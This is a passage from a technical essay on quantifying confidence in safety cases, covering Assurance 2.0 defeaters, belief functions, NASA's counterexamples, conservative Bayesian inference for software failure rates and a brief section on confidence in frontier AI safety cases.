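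A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a particular part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the support for it. If the arm hit a dummy during a trial, that would rebut the claim that the monitor works, whereas using an empty gripper in all the trials would undercut the support they give to that claim.

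When someone attaches a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The assessors then investigate. If they sustain the defeater, the developers must change the argument, and possibly the system. If they refute it, the original argument stands, and the exchange can stay in the file for the next engineer who has the same worry. They can also accept a real but insignificant flaw as a residual doubt.

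For the heavy tool, the defeater might be "the specified stopping distance assumes a light tool". The operator fits the heaviest tool in the factory and measures how far the arm travels. Pearl's approach gave the light-tool assumption a 5% chance and arrived at 0.99 for adequacy. When measuring the arm is feasible, it is clearly better than estimating the chance.

Bloomfield and Rushby also note that if investigation shows a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported, but not false, because the monitor might still be safe for some other reason.

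The method's main weakness is that it covers only doubts that somebody raises. The designers of the Castle Bravo test could have passed such a review if no challenger had asked about lithium-7. A numerical allowance for unknown flaws covers such cases in principle, although nobody knows how large to make it. Users of Assurance 2.0 can only search harder, with reviewers who want to find faults.

### Sorting the doubts that remain

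Some doubts remain after the search. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort them by risk, which depends on how likely the assessors are to be wrong in setting a doubt aside and how severe the worst consequence could be.

| Class | Meaning | What happens to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | One such doubt is above the threshold for concern | Developers must eliminate or mitigate it |
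| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Assessors must manage the total |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | May remain |
| Negligible | Even many together stay below the threshold | May remain |

Assessors usually do this sorting in words, but the minor class requires some arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that checks code automatically but leaves some questions for people to settle by hand, and remark that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Suppose each such question has at most a 0.0001 chance of hiding a fault that leads to harm. Ten questions contribute at most 0.001 and a hundred at most 0.01, so under the operator's limit of 0.005, ten would pass and a hundred would not. Without a figure, reviewers can still object to a hundred, but they can't show where the limit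 lies.

Numbers also help when assessors weigh evidence. An expert who was sure of a claim from the start will still be sure after seeing a test report, and this says nothing about how good the report is. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend comparing the expert's confidence before and after. One of the measures they use, which comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [ P(claim | evidence) / P(claim) ]

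Experts can state their confidence in words, on a scale where "neutral" stands for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. A move from neutral to confident scores log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.26 in base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby call rather lukewarm. They use the scores to compare pieces of evidence and decide where more work would help. When they calculate confidence for a whole argument, they stress that the absolute values "carry little significance".

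### Putting intervals on the same argument

Other researchers also want to keep the tree but put lower and upper bounds on each claim. Most of them use belief functions, from a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. An assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities. The mass on a set measures support for the answer being somewhere in that set, without favouring any member.

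The belief in a set A is the mass that definitely supports A, and the plausibility of A is the mass that doesn't contradict it:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all non-empty sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) = Σ m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

In the urn example, one third of the mass goes on "red" and two thirds on "blue or yellow". No mass supports blue specifically, so blue has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of two thirds, which equal its lower and upper probabilities.

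A claim in an assurance case is either true or false, so there are only three sets to consider: true, false, and "true or false". Suppose an engineer assigns a mass of 0.90 to the claim that the specified stopping distance is right and 0.02 to its being wrong, and leaves 0.08 uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 0.90, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The width of the interval from belief to plausibility is the uncommitted mass, which someone giving a single probability would have to divide between true and false.

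Audun Jøsang's subjective logic combines the same three numbers into an "opinion": belief 0.90, disbelief 0.02 and uncertainty 0.08, which add up to 1. An opinion also includes a base rate, the probability to use where evidence is lacking. With a base rate of 0.5, half the uncertainty counts towards true, which gives a single probability of 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.94. A single probability is convenient for making decisions, but the 0.5 needs as much justification as any other prior.

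For one true-or-false claim, the interval from 0.90 to 0.98 means the same as a credal set containing every probability in that range. In larger problems, every belief function gives a set of lower probabilities, but some credal sets have lower probabilities that no belief function can produce. Belief functions are therefore a special case of credal sets, and the theory's rules for combining evidence distinguish it in practice.

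Much of the work on safety arguments comes from LAAS, a French research laboratory. LAAS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* points out that premises supporting the same statement may complement or duplicate one another, so the group uses different rules for the two cases. Its researchers have also worked on turning experts' opinions into masses, as in *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions*.

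### Combining ten premises

Suppose the argument for the monitor needs ten premises, each with a belief of 0.90 and a plausibility of 0.98. If they are independent, the bounds multiply:

lower bound = 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

upper bound = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The uncommitted share has grown from 0.08 to 0.47, even though the engineer was fairly sure of every premise.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the same team may have written all ten premises under the same deadline. The Fréchet bounds, a standard result in probability, make no assumption about dependence:

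lower bound = max(0, 10 × 0.90 − 9) = 0

upper bound = the smallest of the ten upper bounds = 0.98

The lower bound is 0 because each premise has up to a 0.10 chance of being wrong. If no two premises are ever wrong together, those ten chances add up to 1, and one premise is always wrong. The upper bound is 0.98 because the premises might all be right or wrong together.

| What the assessor asserts | Probability that all the premises are true |
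| --- | --- |
| One premise | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Ten premises, independent | 0.35 to 0.82 |
| Ten premises, any dependence | 0 to 0.98 |

These are bounds on the probability that all ten premises are true, but the monitor may be safe even if one of them is false. Unless every premise is necessary for safety, only the lower bounds apply to the conclusion, and its upper bound becomes 1. This is the numerical version of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that a false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported.

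The intervals are discouraging, but they show how much belief each premise needs. To guarantee a belief of 0.95 that all ten premises hold, with no assumption about dependence, the engineer would need a belief of 0.995 in each. A reader told only that there is "high confidence" in each premise could easily miss how much doubt this allows in total.

But the calculation penalises careful work. An engineer who states an assumption that others left unstated adds a premise, which can only lower the result. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general methods, though they previously proposed both.

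### The NASA counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether any of the methods for calculating confidence could be trusted. Their study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), covers twelve proposals from fifteen papers. Six used belief functions or related theories, five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other) and one used weighted averages. A shorter version of the study appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in 2017.

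They first reproduced the worked example in each paper. Then they changed it, keeping the original weights and rules as far as possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method, and looked for an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve proposals. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't suit this approach.

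One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples applies a belief-function method by Ayoub and colleagues to an argument about 21 hazards. When the evidence is good for every hazard, the method gives the safety claim a sufficiency (its term for belief) of about 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard terrible, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90. The sufficiency of the overall claim fell only to 0.77, so good evidence about the other hazards had hidden a probable danger. When they then relabelled nineteen of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, the figure dropped to 0.08, although nothing about the system had changed.

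In a method based on Bayesian networks, they varied confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering it from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Under a third method, a hazard log counted as very trustworthy even though one hopelessly incompetent engineer had compiled it and another had checked it, because the paperwork about their independence and training was in order.

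Graydon and Holloway concluded that there is no plausible justification for relying on such methods in decisions about critical systems without strong, direct evidence that the methods work. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They also accepted that a method with bad results in a few cases might still beat the alternatives on average, but thought its proponents would need experiments or historical data to show this.

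There was little such evidence. The developers of one method had tested it on 31 Master's students, and those of another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The student experiment also raises a problem for stating confidence in words, because when students rated the same conclusion twice on a five-point verbal scale, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 of a category. Graydon and Holloway did not apply the same tests to qualitative reviews, and they conceded that equally little may be known about how well those work.

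The counterexample with 21 hazards also depends more on combining evidence by averaging than on using intervals. Suppose one of the monitor's ten premises has a belief of 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.10, while the other nine stay at 0.90 to 0.98. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability that all ten are true is between 0 and 0.10, so the nine good premises don't mask the bad one as they would in an average.

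### Replies to the counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby think the failed methods were used to do too much. A method that calculates confidence in an unsound argument has to detect the unsoundness through the calculation, which is a poor way to find it. In Assurance 2.0, assessors settle whether the argument is sound and deal with the defeaters before calculating anything. Nobody could judge a hazard list complete with only 0.1% confidence in it, so that case would never reach the calculation. For less extreme values, assessors multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the side-claim, which gives sensible results. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, then 85% confidence in the hazard list gives 76.5% overall, and 99.9% gives 89.9%.

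This reply handles the extreme cases well, but it depends entirely on a yes-or-no judgement of soundness, and nobody has shown how reliably people make that judgement either.

Bloomfield and Rushby also introduce assumptions in their new calculations. For each step, they ask what share of the possible concerns about a claim its subclaims eliminate. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent and diverse enough, and get about 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95% confidence, which would still hold if the second method overlapped with it. Their own conservative bound for overlapping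 evidence, the larger of the two confidences, would keep the result at 95% or more.

In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim that some software is correct rests on three subclaims with confidences of 99%, 97% and 92%. They average these to get 96%. Without assumptions about how the subclaims depend on each other, the argument guarantees a confidence of only 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.88. Averaging is right when each subclaim covers a separate, equal share of the possible concerns, as when a case treats separate hazards, but a correct specification and a passed test don't divide the concerns this way. Bloomfield and Rushby say this example has more complicated dependencies, and they then analyse it with a Bayesian network whose probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air".

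They reject belief functions for Assurance 2.0, partly because there are so many competing rules for combining evidence. Dempster's original rule multiplies the masses from two independent sources, throws away the part where the sources contradict each other, and scales up what is left. Suppose one reviewer puts 0.9 on the specification being right and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, while another puts 0.9 on its being wrong and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The contradictory part is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Scaling up the remaining 0.19 gives

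mass on right = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

mass on wrong = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

uncommitted mass = 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

The result is an interval from 0.47 to 0.53, narrower than either reviewer's, even though the two flatly disagree. This would mislead anyone who reads a narrow interval as a sign of good evidence. In Assurance 2.0, the second reviewer's objection would be a defeater, and work on the case would stop until someone found out who was right.

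Supporters of belief functions have also kept improving their methods. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* describes a preliminary validation through a survey of safety experts, though this does not yet show that the results are accurate. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, present both a quantitative and a qualitative method. In the first, they convert experts' opinions into numbers and carry these through the argument. In the second, they use qualitative capacities, which replace numbers with grades on an ordered scale, and adapt the questions to experts and the propagation rules to this scale.

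This shows that words can have rules too. Methods with ordered grades generally use minimum and maximum where probability uses multiplication and addition. An argument that needs ten premises is then as strong as its weakest premise, so a single "low" makes the whole argument "low" even if the other nine are "high". That avoids the masking that Graydon and Holloway found. But ten premises graded "high" also give "high", the same result as one premise, while the numerical version fell from 0.90 to 0.35 or less. An ordered scale can't express how small doubts add up, which is a serious loss when a case has hundreds of premises.

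### Confidence in safety cases for AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried out both the verbal and the numerical parts of Assurance 2.0 on a published template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

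Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment, the claim that a developer can notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. They gave the fragment's seven components illustrative probabilities ranging from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying these gives about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the more cautious method gives a lower bound of 0. To reach 95% for this fragment alone, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, which they thought extremely difficult to achieve.

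Bloomfield and Rushby later reconsidered the example and decided that multiplication was exactly right for it. Each stage only matters if the earlier ones succeeded, and the wording of the subclaims already takes this into account. So the figure is low because an argument with those inputs would be weak, not because the formula is overcautious.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible source of probabilities. They had language models play the experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of pooling expert estimates, and asked how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up. Over ten runs, the estimates for a given defeater had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the process is repeatable, but not that the estimates are right. As Graydon and Holloway point out, someone who always reported medium confidence would also give perfectly repeatable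 answers.

Despite these difficulties, Barrett and colleagues recommend assessing confidence with techniques like those of Assurance 2.0, because the process improves the safety case even when the numbers aren't credible. They found no standard guidelines for AI developers and want some created. They also want people outside the developer to be given the job of attacking the safety case. For executives deciding on deployment, they suggest a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. That seems wise, since a case can have excellent arguments but low numerical confidence, and an executive should know both.

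They propose another class of residual doubt, called contextual doubt, for changes outside the developer's control. For the monitor, this might be a new shift pattern that puts more people near the robot. A proof can't rule out such changes, and a review on the day of approval may not foresee them, so somebody has to keep watching for them after the system starts work.

Company policy on releasing models has also relied on words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group made recommendations, and the company's leaders decided. Because "sufficiently minimized" gives no probability or range, two members of the group could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the model passed. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls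 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

### Words and a numerical target

The robot arm's operator accepts a probability of harm of at most 0.005. Suppose the assessors have refuted every defeater and say they are "confident" that the verification is adequate. As before, they can defend a cap of 0.1 on the probability of harm if the verification is inadequate. On Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, "confident" stands for 0.9, so the probability of harm is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is above the operator's limit, and the monitor fails. "Very confident" stands for 0.99, which gives about 0.001, and the monitor passes. The decision therefore depends on whether the assessors say "confident" or "very confident", and on numbers that Bloomfield and Rushby offered only as an example.

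Leaving the words unconverted doesn't help, because different readers will convert them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people read "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major failure. But they also cite the *Challenger* disaster, where engineers expressed serious concerns in words about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, and managers relied instead on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

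Defenders of words argue that an invented number can't be meaningfully combined with a target either, because the result of the multiplication is no more reliable than the number itself. This is a strong argument against an assessor who writes 0.99 because the form requires a number. Graydon and Holloway also warn that apparent precision may lead people to trust a figure more than an equally uncertain description.

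Yet Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest refining a risk estimate by entering confidence in the assurance argument into the total-probability formula, in the place where the monitor's assessors put the probability of adequacy. Anyone with a numerical target needs something like that formula, which requires confidence to be stated as a number.

The defence is weaker against bounds, because an assessor who can't justify 0.99 may still be able to justify "at least 0.96", and with the cap of 0.1 that is enough to meet the target. If the evidence doesn't support even a modest lower bound, the interval for adequacy should be vacuous, and the assessor can't show that the monitor meets the target. Putting the interval into words wouldn't change that. But the intervals need evidence, and a written record of defeaters is some of the best available. It gives a reason for "at least 0.96" that a colleague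 can examine, and it lists what would make the assessor withdraw that bound.

A standard can also connect confidence stated in words to a numerical target. Under the guidelines for aircraft software, developers meet a list of objectives and never have to calculate their own confidence. The safety record of commercial aircraft gives some reason to trust this arrangement, even though the objectives are only loosely linked to failure rates. Barrett and colleagues note that advanced AI has no such standard, so its developers must work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

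## The case for a worst-case bound from partial beliefs

An assessor who can defend "at least 0.96" but not 0.99 has only a partial belief and no good way to complete it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, a distribution over every possible value of the unknown quantity, and hardly anyone has evidence for all of that.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 99% confidence that the monitor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.0005. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and together they form a credal set. The assessor uses Bayes' theorem to update each prior on the same test results, then reports the worst answer.

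Engineers had already been reasoning a little like this. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The original requirement for its computer-based channel was a pfd of 0.0001, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it, and the regulators eventually accepted 0.001. At one stage people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 0.0001, it was cautious enough to treat 0.001 as the true figure. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out when that argument is valid.

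### One belief and no tests

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y, and will say nothing more. Only the mean of the assessor's distribution matters for a single demand, so the worst prior is the one with the largest mean. It puts the whole 1 − x at y, the highest value that the stated belief allows, and the remaining x at 1, where the system always fails:

worst-case P(failure) = y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

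The upper bound of 0.02000098 for the robot's monitor has the same form, with a doubt of 0.02 and a one-in-a-million chance of harm if the verification is adequate.

The Sizewell argument works only if x + y − xy is at most 0.001. With y at 0.0001, x can be at most 0.0009 / 0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the experts would have needed 99.91% confidence that the pfd was below 0.0001. They couldn't even agree that the evidence justified high confidence. Claiming a smaller y hardly helps, because the bound can never be smaller than the doubt x. Even with y at one in a billion, they would have needed 99.9% confidence. The engineers' reasoning was sound in form but required much more confidence than they had, and Bishop and colleagues concede that the formula alone is too conservative to be useful.

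### Adding failure-free operation

Suppose the monitor handles n demands without failing. Bishop and colleagues assume that the demands are independent and representative of real use, and that the test oracle (whatever determines whether each response was right) is always correct.

The old worst case no longer works, because a monitor that always fails can't pass even one test. The new one again has two points. It keeps 1 − x at y and moves x to some value z:

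worst-case P(failure) = [ y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx ] / [ (1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx ]

Here z is the value that makes the result largest. It has to be high enough to raise the result substantially but low enough that the monitor could plausibly have passed. After 50 demands, z is about 0.02, a failure rate of one in 50.

With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005, the bound starts at 0.010495 and drops to 0.000573 after only 50 failure-free demands. No number of further successes can take it below 0.0005, because the stated belief allows the whole 0.99 probability to lie at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues doubt that a real expert would still refuse to go below 0.0005 after a very long failure-free record.

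Their solution is to let the assessor give some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. They think experts would find this more natural than estimating a tiny pfd, since a simple design and a formal proof are reasons to believe that the developers got everything right. The effect is large, as the table shows for an assessor who puts 0.9 on perfection and keeps the same 99% confidence in 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | Worst case, nothing said about perfection | Worst case, 0.9 probability of perfection |
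| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000032 |

### Surviving the rest of its life

The monitor's performance over its whole working life matters more to the factory than its performance on the next demand. Suppose the assessor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the monitor being perfect, says nothing about the other 0.1, and has seen the monitor handle k demands without failure. What is the worst-case probability that it also handles the next k?

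Let p be the pfd of an imperfect monitor and write u = (1 − p)ᵏ for its chance of surviving k demands. Its chance of surviving both periods is u². A perfect monitor survives everything, so

P(no future failure | no past failure) = (0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u) = (9 + u²) / (9 + u)

Since p is unknown, u could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting the ratio's derivative to zero gives u² + 18u − 9 = 0, so u = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487. The ratio there is 2u, or about 0.974. Spreading the 0.1 over several values of p can't lower the ratio further, because for a given average of u, the average of u² is smallest when u takes only one value.

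The answer doesn't depend on k, although the most damaging pfd does. That pfd is about 0.00072 if each period contains 1,000 demands, and a thousand times smaller if each contains a million. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of no failure was 0.9, with the other 0.1 of belief placed at a pfd of 1. A failure-free record as long as the future period therefore cuts the worst-case chance of a failure in that period from 10% to 2.6%.

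The worst-case chance of survival depends on the ratio of past to future demands. If there are a tenth as many future demands as past ones, the same method gives about 0.996. If there are ten times as many, it gives 0.927, and the figure falls back toward 0.9 as the number of future demands grows without limit. Testing can't raise the worst-case belief in perfection itself, because an imperfect monitor with a tiny enough pfd would have produced the same record.

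In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) avoid this by replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd too small to matter over the system's life. For example, a reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. With a pfd of 0.0001, it has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failure. Testing can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, although in their examples the gain is modest for realistic numbers of tests.

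### The general solution and the price of caution

In 2013, Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo studied the case where the assessor gives a probability that the system is perfect and states no other beliefs about its probability of failure on demand (pfd). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for any number of stated beliefs. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into intervals and gives each interval a probability. The worst prior then puts all of each interval's probability at one point, usually an endpoint.

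When there have been k successes and no failures, a single critical value y* determines where those points are. Each interval's probability moves as close to y* as the interval allows, and the worst-case chance that the next m demands all succeed is

(1 − y*)ᵐ × (m + k) / k

For m = k this is 2(1 − y*)ᵏ, which is the 2u found above. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the result approaches the one an ordinary Bayesian would get from a complete prior.

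Salako and Muhammad also connect the method to a decision rule. Γ-maximin selects the option whose worst expected value over the credal set is best. Here the options are to accept the software, which is worth its unknown chance of surviving the next m demands, or to reject it, which is worth a fixed amount equal to the lowest acceptable chance. The rule accepts the software when the worst-case bound is at least that high. With a minimum of 0.97, the monitor in the last example passes at 0.974, and with 0.98 it fails. (Other decision rules for credal sets may disagree.)

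This caution can require a much longer test. Salako and Muhammad consider a requirement of about 99% probability that the next 46 demands succeed. An assessor with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, needs 4,602 demands without failure. They compare this with the worst case over all priors that give three intervals of pfd the same probabilities as the uniform prior does. Those probabilities are 0.000001 for a pfd up to 0.000001, 0.000099 for a pfd between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and 0.9999 for a pfd above 0.0001.

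| Failures during the test | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Both assessors assign the same probabilities to the three intervals, so the tenfold difference in the first row comes entirely from how belief is spread inside them. The uniform prior spreads its 0.9999 up to a pfd of 1. Half of that probability is on software that fails most of the time, which a handful of successful tests rules out. In the worst case, the formula puts the entire 0.9999 at a pfd of about 0.00024. Software with that pfd just misses the requirement, yet it would pass 4,602 tests about a third of the time. Most of the confidence produced by the uniform prior comes from ruling out very unreliable software that nobody thought they had, even though the prior looks neutral.

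The figure of 46,861 is specific to an assessor who starts out 99.99% sure that the pfd is above 0.0001, which would be an odd opinion of a formally verified monitor. If the assessor instead gives a probability of 0.9 to the monitor being perfect and says nothing about how the remaining 0.1 is distributed, the formula for possible perfection shows that the same requirement is met after about 160 failure-free demands. The stated beliefs therefore matter far more than the testing, and the assessor's main job is to justify the 0.9. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial beliefs will strongly influence the result when reliability requirements are very high.

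### What one failure does

Suppose the monitor fails once in a million demands. If the assessor's only stated belief was a 0.9 probability of perfection, the worst-case probability that the next demand succeeds is now zero, even though most people would put the monitor's pfd at around one in a million.

The failure proves that the monitor isn't perfect, so the 0.9 probability of perfection drops to zero. The assessor didn't specify where the other 0.1 lies, so one permissible prior places it all at a pfd of 0.999999. Bayes' theorem then gives that pfd a probability of 1, because this prior allows no other pfd for an imperfect monitor, even though a monitor that bad would almost never succeed 999,999 times in a million. The pfd can be arbitrarily close to 1, which drives the bound to zero.

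Dividing the range into two intervals, say above and below 0.0001, has the same problem. The probability in the lower interval can all sit at zero, where the failure eliminates it. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor needs at least three intervals, with a middle one that excludes both perfection and very high failure rates. For example, an assessor might give 0.9 to a pfd of at most 0.000001, 0.09 to the range from there to 0.0001, and 0.01 to anything higher. After a failure, the 0.09 remains as a rival to the worst possibilities, and further successes favour it. The worst-case chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands then climbs towards 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. (An assessor who also puts a separate probability on exact perfection needs three intervals in addition to it.)

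Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that a bound of zero is too conservative, since the bound shows what the stated beliefs fail to rule out. They are right, but nobody who has watched 999,999 successes should act on that bound. Such a person clearly believes more than they wrote down. The assessor has to write down these further beliefs before the test, because anyone who adds an interval after seeing an unwelcome result can choose it to get the answer they want.

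### Beliefs about two channels

In Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel theorem, an assessor's beliefs about the ordinary channel's probability of failure on demand and the backup's probability of imperfection may be connected. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability for common faults, but a conservative assessor can instead make no assumption about the connection.

The assessor may state only that the averages are 0.001 for the robot's control software and 0.01 for the monitor. In the worst case, the control software either never fails or always fails, and if it always fails, the monitor is certain to be imperfect. The bound on system failure is then 0.001, the same as it would be without the monitor.

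Zhao and colleagues get a similar result from stated confidence levels. Their assessor is 95% confident that the ordinary channel's pfd is below 0.00001, and 95% confident that the backup's probability of not being quasi-perfect is below 0.01. The worst-case probability of system failure is still about 0.05, because both 5% doubts may be correct at once, and the stated beliefs don't limit how high either probability is in that case.

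Upper limits on the two numbers greatly reduce the bound. If the assessor is also certain that the first number is at most 0.001 and the second at most 0.1, the bad 5% contributes only 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005. Everything else, including the small pfd that quasi-perfection allows, adds about 0.0000002, so the total is 0.0000052. But the assessor must be certain of both limits, and a requirement that both teams misunderstood could make them false.

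A different approach is to state a belief about the dependence itself. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe engineers who multiplied two cautious channel figures and hoped that the caution would make up for any dependence. They replace that hope with a stated probability d that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. Even then, the system can't be worse than its better channel. With channel pfds of 0.0001 and 0.001, the bound before any testing is

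0.0000001 × (1 − d) + 0.0001 × d

With d = 0.1 this is about 0.00001, ten times a target of one in a million, and the assessor would need 43,667 failure-free demands to reach the target. With d = 0.01 the bound starts only just above the target, and 1,055 failure-free demands are enough. Evidence that the teams worked differently could replace tens of thousands of tests, although it isn't obvious how to justify d = 0.01 rather than 0.1.

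Littlewood and Rushby had assumed, as the worst case, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that this assumption causes a serious problem when it is built into a prior and updated on the results for each channel separately. Suppose the control software fails once and the backup monitor handles that demand correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect monitor would have failed too, so the monitor must be perfect, and a single failure of the worse channel makes the system look certain to be safe.

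Recording only whether the whole system failed avoids that absurd result but throws away important evidence. If the monitor fails on a demand that the control software handles, the system survives and the record shows a success, even though the monitor has just proved imperfect.

Popov's criticism rules out using the assumption to learn from channel failures. The theorem still holds, because an upper bound can assume the worst about the next failure even if the worst is not true. An assessor should first update on the channel results, using a model in which an imperfect monitor sometimes succeeds when the control software fails, and then apply the bound.

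### A prior that nobody holds

Popov also says the extreme priors behind these bounds would be very hard to justify. Nobody believes the monitor's pfd is either exactly 0.0005 or exactly 0.02. The prior also changes with the evidence. Its high point was 1 before testing, 0.02 after 50 demands and about 0.0015 after 1,000, so no single person could have held all these beliefs in turn.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated constraints describe the assessor's beliefs, and the worst prior only shows how bad things could be if those constraints hold. This is a good reply, and it points to the best argument for the method. A developer and a regulator may have completely different priors. But if both accept that the probability of perfection is at least 0.9, and both accept the assumptions about testing, then both must accept that the monitor's chance of surviving the second k demands is at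 least 0.974, whatever else they disagree about.

But the reply relies entirely on the constraints, and a worst-case calculation doesn't justify a 0.9 that had no justification to begin with. Popov complains that papers on CBI don't explain how a practitioner should obtain the constraints. Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution, where safety requirements usually lie. Salako and Muhammad list how to elicit partial beliefs from varied evidence as an open question.

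### Conservative about what?

A prior that is worst for one claim may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor has 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, then sees 50 failure-free demands. The prior that maximises the chance of failure on the next demand places the remaining 0.01 probability at a pfd of about 0.02, and the tests reduce that probability to about 0.0037. Someone who reused this prior would claim 99.6% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0006. But the 0.01 could instead lie just above 0.0006, where 50 tests would barely reduce it. The worst-case confidence in this claim is therefore 99.0%, and reusing the prior understates the possible doubt by more than half.

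Reusing the bound itself can instead be too pessimistic. Before testing, the same assessor's worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.010495. Treating that as a known pfd gives a 0.35 chance of surviving 100 demands. The worst-case chance of survival is actually 0.99 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.94, because the monitor fails on the first demand if the doubt is justified and otherwise has a pfd of only 0.0005.

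Littlewood and Povyakalo say that "conservative" in their paper refers only to the mean, and Bishop and colleagues warn that each measure needs its own worst prior. Assessors therefore need to repeat the calculation for every claim, which takes little computation. A safety case that calls an assessment "conservative" should say which claim it bounds. Assessing several claims at once is harder, and Salako and Muhammad leave it to future work.

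### Tests that share a weakness

So far the worst case has ranged over priors, and the tests have been assumed independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, question that assumption. In their model, each demand fails with probability p, and after a failure, the next demand fails with probability λ. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than p, successes and failures come in runs, and if λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first.

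In that extreme case, a monitor with pfd p passes any number of tests with probability 1 − p. A monitor with a pfd slightly worse than 0.0001 would then have almost a 0.9999 chance of a perfect record, whether it faced ten demands or ten million.

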